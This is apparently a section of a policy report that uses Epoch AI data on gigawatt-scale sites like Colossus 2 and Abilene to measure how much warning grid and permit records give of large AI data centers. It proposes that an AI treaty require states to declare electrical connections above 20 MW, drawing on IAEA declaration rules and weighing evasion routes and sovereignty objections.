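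For the largest sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of total facility power. Part of that range was a forecast, including the one-year minimum, which was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. A year later, Epoch AI's timelines imply that three sites have reached 1 GW:

- Colossus 2 took about 15 months.
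- Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, took 25 months.
- Abilene took 29 months.

The updated range is 1.3 to 2.4 years, but it leaves out slower sites that have not finished. Work began at Meta's Prometheus in 2022 and at Microsoft's Atlanta data center in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that neither has reached 1 GW.

A data center usually starts computing long before it reaches a gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated the time from project start to first operating phase for 20 American sites in Epoch AI's database. Projects that relied mainly on on-site power averaged 13 months, and those that relied mainly on the grid averaged 25. The researchers raised these to 18 and 30 months for their final estimates, because grid queues have grown and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects.

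It also estimated the time from project approval to first operation in other countries, averaging grid and on-site power. The estimates were 22 months for the UAE before the war with Iran, 24 for the United States, 34 for Britain and 42 for Germany. The study rates its confidence in the figures for countries other than the United States as moderate to low. The figures also leave out early planning and permitting, when some of the first public records appear, so outsiders could get more warning than this.

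All these estimates depend on what counts as the start of computing. Oracle began delivering chips to Abilene in June 2025, about 13 months after land clearing began, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first building's full operation to late September, after 16 months. Where Epoch AI lacks direct evidence, it assumes that a building starts 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the power or cooling equipment is not ready. A difference of two or three months between sites may therefore mean little.

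### Warning time in five cases

Warning time in the table starts at the first public record of any kind, including a company's announcement. The Virginia project is the planned 300 MW data center that Dominion's Amethyst substation will serve.

| Project | First request | First public record | First visible construction | First computing | Warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | Unknown | June 5, 2024 | April 24, 2024 | July 22, 2024 | 1.5 |
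| Stargate Abilene | Unknown | January 2025 or earlier | May 31, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | At least 8 |
| Meta, Louisiana | Unknown (first meeting January 2024) | October 30, 2024 | December 20, 2024 | January 2028, projected | 38 |
| Khazna, Ajman | Unknown | October 15, 2024 | May 3, 2024 | December 2026, planned | 26 |
| Amethyst, Virginia | Unknown | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown (power requested for October 2031) | 69–81 if computing starts then |

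The date of the formal request is unknown in every case, so an outsider can't calculate how long any of these projects actually waited for a connection.

Electricity records provided the first public notice only in Louisiana and Virginia. Colossus and Ajman first became public through announcements. The warning for Abilene starts with an air permit application for on-site gas turbines, filed in January 2025 according to Cleanview. Regulators issued the first permit within two weeks, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An earlier announcement or local filing would lengthen this warning, so eight months is a minimum.

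An existing 200 MW substation was enough for Abilene's first two buildings. The 1 GW substation beside it was still unfinished when the first building started operating, and Epoch AI first judged it complete from a July 2026 image. Anyone waiting for that substation to be finished would have noticed the data center's start about ten months late.

In Memphis and Ajman, construction was visible before the projects were announced. Counting from the first visible work, the warning would be 3 months for Colossus in Memphis, 16 for Abilene, 31 for Ajman and 36 for Louisiana. But the first visible work in Memphis, according to Epoch AI, was a new road beside an old factory, and nobody could have recognized an AI cluster from that.

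Only the two shortest warnings in the table are for data centers known to be running. This is partly because few projects that became public in 2024 or later could have given four years' warning and already be finished. The longer warnings depend on planned dates, and the Virginia customer could still withdraw.

The final warning time for Ajman can be misleading because about 15 months of it came from delay. Under Khazna's original schedule, outsiders would have had only 9 to 11 months' warning. A government that planned around the announcement would have had more time than it expected, but it could not have known this at the start.

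Such delays are common. More than half of data-center projects in 2025 ran at least three months late, according to Facilities Management Advisor's summary of JLL's findings. In February 2026, Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due that year could be late, and found no sign of construction for as much as 11 GW of the planned capacity, Axios reports.

A completed Virginia project would make a better comparison than Amethyst. Epoch AI estimates that STACK Infrastructure's NVA02 campus there had computing capacity equivalent to 61,000 H100s in October 2024. But PJM's planning slides omit customers' names, which makes it hard to match a running data center like NVA02 to its first record.

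Warning time also depends on how much computing power a government is concerned about. For Colossus 2, the first electricity record was the Memphis utility's update of May 5, 2025. The first cluster there was running by October 19, 5.5 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The site passed 1 GW of total power in June 2026, so a government concerned only about gigawatt-scale clusters would have had 13 months of warning.

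### Why the developers in the greatest hurry give the least warning

Because of a selection effect, grid records give the most notice of the least urgent projects. When a developer joins a long queue, outsiders have years to find its records, but a developer that can't accept the wait has good reason to supply its own power.

Data center developers have a strong financial reason to hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center in the United States and found that a one-year delay would cost $543 million, about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling the cost of on-site turbines would add $168 million, slightly less than the $178 million cost of a three-month delay. Paying twice the usual price for turbines would therefore be worthwhile if it got the data center running three months sooner. The exact amounts are uncertain because they depend on future computing prices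 and the model handles short delays crudely, but the advantage of starting early is large.

An average across projects can hide how little warning the first cluster to start may give. Suppose ten developers plan clusters of the same size. Nine wait for the grid and give 36 months' warning, while the tenth uses turbines and gives two months' warning. The average is 32.6 months, but the tenth developer's cluster will probably start first.

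Many of the largest clusters use on-site power. At least three of the top five in Epoch AI's latest ranking (Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus) have relied on nearby gas plants for some or nearly all of their power. Cleanview reports that Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation.

On-site power can be slow. Meta finished its tents at Prometheus but had to wait for their gas plant, and Cleanview finds that Stargate sites are taking longer than competitors' data centers. xAI was faster in Memphis because it used an existing building and portable turbines.

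Majkut and colleagues explain that FERC's June 2026 orders are mainly meant to speed up grid connections. If the orders work, more developers may choose the grid and appear in its records, but the records would give less warning because less time would pass between a data center's first record and its first computing.

### Did five sites reach 1 GW when Epoch AI expected?

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five American data centers would pass 1 GW of total facility power, which includes cooling and electrical losses, between January and July 2026. The table multiplies Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power, which excludes those loads, by Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building.

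| Site | Forecast for 1 GW total | When it passed 1 GW total | Latest IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not yet; about 763 MW | 636 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not yet; about 811 MW | 676 MW |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | About November 2026 | 824 MW |

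None of the five data centers reached 1 GW in the month that Epoch AI expected. Two had reached 1 GW by the end of July, and a third probably did in November. Measured by IT power, none had reached 1 GW by July. New Carlisle reached that level in October, and Colossus 2 by early December.

The warning at New Carlisle came closest to the start of operation. An image from February 9 showed unfinished generators at five buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, those buildings were running by March 23 and raised the site's IT power from 626 to 910 MW and its total power from about 751 to 1,092 MW.

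Colossus 2 was four months late. Its total power was only about 690 MW in April, then roughly doubled by mid-June. The evidence is unusually good because SpaceX listed the chips and power of each phase in its IPO filing. Epoch AI checked the expansion against the cooling equipment and turbines.

The Abilene date is less certain. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Those six would use about 882 MW in total, so a seventh would take the site past 1 GW. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI estimated November 1 from how long an earlier building had taken.

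Even the capacity already running at Abilene was hard to judge. On April 17, Epoch AI reported that about 0.6 GW of total power was operational. Five days later, according to its *Changelog*, it cut the estimate to about 0.3 GW because a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were running. It also moved the expected date for the last two buildings from July to November.

Microsoft's Atlanta site will probably not reach 1 GW in its present form. Epoch AI called it "borderline" in the forecast but now projects no growth beyond 636 MW of IT power. Cooling and losses would have to add 57 percent for the site to reach 1 GW, and they typically add 20 to 50 percent.

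The error was largest for Prometheus. On Epoch AI's current timeline, total power passes 1 GW in July 2027, 14 months later than the forecast. Part of the change came in April 2026, when Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent from the cluster after an industry expert explained that they did not hold the AI chips it had assumed. These buildings still use electricity, so Meta's total load in the area may be closer to the original forecast than the AI cluster's load is.

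The test is limited because Epoch AI made both the forecasts and most of the later estimates. The usual error in its IT figures could also shift some of these dates by months. Data centers typically use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so a 1 GW site might average 600 to 800 MW on the utility's meter.

Epoch AI was forecasting only two to eight months ahead, for sites where construction was already well advanced, and it was too optimistic about all five. This is the safer error for early warning, because a government relying on the forecasts would have prepared too soon rather than too late. Forecasts made years ahead from connection requests are likely to be much less accurate.

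### What governments could do with the time

With three or more years of warning, as in Louisiana, a government could pass a law or negotiate limits with other countries before the computing starts. But records this early are weaker evidence that a project will go ahead, and perhaps nobody yet knows which chips it will use. Any limit could also become outdated. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, it would grow about 35-fold in three years.

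One to two years of warning would cover most of the construction of a typical large site. A treaty body could use this time to agree on inspections and have meters or other monitoring equipment installed before the building fills with chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so inspectors could plan to be there for their arrival. At New Carlisle, Amazon's next 14 buildings appeared in an air permit filed in May 2026, and Epoch AI expects them to be running in March 2028. That leaves a treaty body 22 months to prepare for another 888 MW of IT power.

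Six months is probably enough time to investigate one site, but not to create the legal authority to do so. The Texas audit of at least 250 projects is due to take about four months, under authority the state already had. Inspecting one data center could be much faster if the developer had to cooperate.

With less than two months' warning, as at Colossus, a government could buy satellite images and question the developer and the utility. Ordinary approval procedures would be too slow, as TVA's late vote in Memphis showed. A treaty body with the same warning could inspect the site before the data center started operating only if it already had the right to enter and inspectors ready to go.

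## Declaring large electrical connections under an AI treaty

No treaty limits AI computing yet, but researchers have drafted one and proposed many ways to check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, five of which include power monitoring, mainly to find sites that a state has hidden. Under a duty to declare large connections, the state would instead list its own connections, and other states would look for any missing from the list.

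### What existing proposals say about power

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods that a state can use without another state's permission. The monitoring state could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, then roughly estimate a site's computing from its energy use. Economists have used electricity consumption in a similar way to question China's reported growth. The method may catch only large violations, and the monitored state could evade it by masking a data center's consumption or placing it inside a power plant.

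*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a measure closer to a declaration of connections, in which each country would disclose all its data centers above about 5 MW. It favors tracking chips instead, because some of those data centers run classified government networks, there are too many to inspect easily, and most contain no AI chips. (Non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity in 2024.) The study also describes "power accounting", in which inspectors compare a declared site's electricity consumption with what its declared chips should use. This is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers.

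In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose putting power meters inside declared data centers for the same purpose. To find undeclared ones, they suggest using satellite images, public information, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites. They treat these methods only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them, and rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

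*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with the most detailed declaration duty. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban large training runs and require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of the location, type, number and connections of its chips, which it would update at least every 90 days. Each state would also give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

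Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but do not count on it for smaller ones. They suggest inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center.

None of these four proposals requires states to declare electrical connections. The draft treaty requires them to declare chips and the buildings that house them, so a state could give notice of a new site as little as 14 days before its chips arrive, compared with the 47 days' public notice in Memphis. The treaty's technical body would have to approve each transfer, so it could delay the chips, but it would have little time to prepare inspections. If states also had to declare large electrical connections, the body could have years to prepare.

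### The nuclear rule on when to declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to decide how early a state should report a new facility. Its safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons, require design information for each nuclear facility. The original 1976 rule normally let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so it could build most of an enrichment plant before telling the agency. The IAEA's board changed the rule in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program. Under the new rule, "modified Code 3.1", a state must report a facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorizes construction.

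Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not change the arrangement on its own. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, four days before the American, British and French leaders exposed it. Iran said construction had begun in the second half of 2007.

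Iran's notice was about two years late under the modified rule but early under the old one, which would not have required notice until June 2011 because enrichment at Fordow began only that December. An AI treaty should therefore put the deadline in its main text and state that no party can return to a weaker version. Such a rule can still fail to reveal a hidden site. Western intelligence agencies found Fordow before Iran declared it, but the modified rule gave the IAEA grounds to treat Iran's failure to report the plant as a violation before it had enriched anything.

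For AI data centers, a deadline tied only to the decision to build would be hard to enforce, because a developer may pursue several sites before choosing one. A fixed deadline of 180 days before computing begins would delay the fastest projects. For Colossus, the deadline would have been January 24, 2024, three months before the first visible construction, so xAI could have complied only by deciding to build sooner or starting computing later. Developers would resist such a delay, but inspectors might need the extra time.

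A treaty could combine the two rules by requiring a state to declare a connection when the developer makes a binding commitment, and in any case at least 180 days before the first AI chips arrive. In Dominion's territory, the state would have to declare the connection once the construction letter is signed, about three years before energization.

### What the duty would specify

The table gives one possible set of terms, based on the problems in the earlier cases.

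| Term | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Size | 20 MW of total supply at one site, including planned expansions |
| Who declares | The state, using separate reports from the utility and the customer |
| Stage | Binding contract, major equipment order or start of construction, whichever comes first; at least 180 days before AI chips arrive |
| On-site generation | Counts toward the 20 MW, including mobile turbines, even if the site has no grid connection |
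| Aggregation | The state adds up sites that serve the same chip owner or main user |
| Confidentiality | The treaty body receives the details; the public receives totals |
| Updates | Every 90 days, with metered peak demand and any change in owner, user or purpose |
| Inspection | Routine visits during construction, and visits at short notice to suspect sites |

States should first declare their existing large connections, because a state could put chips in an old factory without requesting more power. They should also have to submit a new declaration when a declared site changes purpose.

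The rule on generation has to cover power plants too. Otherwise a state could hide a data center inside a plant, where it would not appear as a grid customer, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The state would have to declare any load of 20 MW or more that a plant supplies directly, apart from the plant's own equipment.

Utilities and customers should report separately because each knows things the other may not. The utility knows the contracted power and the meter readings, while the customer knows which company will own the chips. In China, planning agencies may know about a project before the grid company does, so the state would need to collect the agencies' records as well.

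Inspections during construction also have a nuclear precedent. IAEA inspectors visit facilities to check that the building matches its declared design and has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest using the same method to look for rooms that could hold undeclared AI clusters. At a data center, inspectors could also trace each power cable and gas line into the building while the walls are still open.

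A serious weakness of the draft treaty is that the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspect site) on its own territory. A state must grant access within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agrees by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's first members. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. A connection register would be much more useful if a significant mismatch automatically gave inspectors the right to visit.

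### A worked example with a 20 MW threshold

If a state declares every new connection above 20 MW, the list will include many places that have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants can use power as steadily as data centers do, and large hospitals and universities also have continuous loads.

No published count of U.S. factories with connections above 20 MW is readily available, but total industrial electricity use allows a rough upper estimate. American industry buys about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A factory with a 20 MW connection, running at 70 percent of capacity, uses about 0.12 terawatt-hours a year. If every industrial customer were that size, there would be about 8,000 of them. The real number is probably far lower, because smaller factories use part of the total and the largest plants use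 much more than 20 MW each. If one in 30 were new each year, the list would gain at most about 270 factories a year.

Suppose a state declares 300 new connections, describing 200 as factories and 100 as data centers. At 20 challenge inspections a year, inspectors would need ten years to visit the factories alone. They would have to rule out most of them using satellite images, which can show a cement plant's kiln or a smelter's long halls and regular deliveries of raw material. If inspectors can identify 190 of the 200 from images, they can visit the other ten within the annual limit.

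Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW on average. But a miner can use its output to prove much of its activity, because anyone can quickly check that the results are genuine. A mine that uses 75 MW but can account for only 40 MW of mining would warrant an inspection.

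For the declared data centers, inspectors would compare each site's power with the chip register. Suppose one site has a 150 MW connection and 60,000 registered H100s. By the conversion used earlier, those chips need 105 to 122 MW. The spare capacity means little by itself, since customers in Virginia contract for far more power than they use. But if the meter shows that the site is drawing 150 MW, the extra 28 to 45 MW could be running 14,000 to 26,000 undeclared H100s. It could also be running ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to look inside.

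The comparison also has to start from the images and chip records, since a hidden site will not be on the list.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| A new high-voltage line ends at a large building with no declared connection | The utility built early, or the customer has not reached the reporting stage | High |
| A declared factory has data-center cooling and few deliveries | It has not started production | High |
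| A buyer of tens of thousands of AI chips has no declared site | The chips are in storage or the buyer resold them | High |
| Registered chips need more power than all declared sources can supply | Some chips are not yet installed | High if they are running |
| Metered power is well above the registered chips' needs | The building also has ordinary servers | Moderate |
| A declared data center has no registered AI chips | It hosts websites or business software | Low |
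| A declared site shows no construction | The project is late or canceled | Low |

Chip records also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, which would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. A connection register could help narrow the search for these chips, because anyone who wanted to run them would need power.

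### Clusters that the register would miss

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner did not try to hide them, but that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 17 to 20 MW by the conversion used earlier, which is close to the 20 MW threshold.

Electricity records, like images, are poorly suited to finding small data centers. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents needs roughly 100 kilowatts, which would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

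The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is lower still. Servers with that many chips draw about 20 kilowatts, one-thousandth of the proposed threshold for connections. No grid operator studies a load that small, so finding clusters near the draft's limit depends on sales records, declarations by owners and whistleblowers.

A connection register could not enforce the draft's central rule, because even a cluster just below 20 MW could break it quickly. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach that total in 1.2 days, 1,000 in about 12 days, and 16 in two years.

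Declaring large electrical connections suits proposals with higher limits much better. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that cap a cluster's speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a cap of 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes 10²⁰. If both mean 16-bit operations, the caps equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, which would need roughly 20 and 200 MW. Most clusters that broke either cap would need enough power to appear on the list of declared connections, if the state declared them honestly.

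A state could still stay below the threshold by dividing the computing among smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, each needing only about 9 to 10 MW. The study suggests that a state might accept 30 percent higher costs to do this. Counting all sites with the same chip owner together would catch an honest company, but a government running a secret project would give each site a different owner.

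As chips become more efficient, larger clusters will also fall below a fixed power threshold. The same study estimates that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly tenfold in five years. After five years, the treaty body would have to lower the threshold to about 2 MW to keep catching clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would add many ordinary businesses to the list. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by banning research into more efficient AI chips.

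Off-grid power is the most direct way to keep a data center of any size off the list. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible but probably much harder to hide during construction than an underground site with its own power. A data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be easier to hide than either. Such a building might well appear on the connection list as a factory, so inspectors should check a random sample of factories as well as the suspicious ones.

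### Sovereignty, commercial and security objections

Wasil and colleagues warn that states may reject intrusive checks as a threat to their sovereignty, especially when tensions are high. A list of connections is less intrusive than inspectors in a server hall, and Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most other intelligence. They also propose that countries start by voluntarily sharing information, such as the number of data centers above an agreed size. Countries could share connection lists at the same stage, before agreeing to any limits.

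The objection is much stronger for military sites, some of which use more than 20 MW. The European Union exempts data centers used only for defense from its reporting duty, but the same exemption in an AI treaty would cover the sites where a state would be most likely to hide a cluster. A better compromise would still list the location and total power of military sites, but rely more on meters and less on visits inside. The draft treaty already allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union shared more than this under the 1991 START treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

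Companies already try to keep planned loads from competitors, so they would object to declaring them. IAEA staff must protect commercial secrets and face criminal penalties for leaks, and a treaty body could adopt the same rules. But the draft requires its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Beijing would learn of an American company's expansion plans years before the data centers opened, and Chinese companies would have the same problem. To reveal less, states could first declare planned loads in broad ranges, such as 20 to 100 MW, then declare the exact load and the chips' owner 180 days before the chips arrive. Inspectors would still know that a large site was coming, but they would have less time to check its details.

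Countries would also have to change their laws. Under current law, a British official who disclosed a customer's connection request could be committing a crime, and US federal authority over retail customers is disputed. Treaties often require such changes. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make private companies comply with it.

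The security objection is that attackers could use a list of large data centers to choose targets. The concern is realistic, since Iran's armed forces have already published a map showing the Stargate site in the UAE. Scher and colleagues, who support the draft treaty, want chips concentrated in fewer places partly because other states could then disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement. A government that fears such an attack has good reason to keep sites off the list.

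The list would reveal little about a finished gigawatt campus that satellites do not already show. It would reveal more about planned sites, but there is little to attack there until the chips arrive. The security risk would therefore be greatest for small or disguised military sites, which a government would be least likely to declare honestly.
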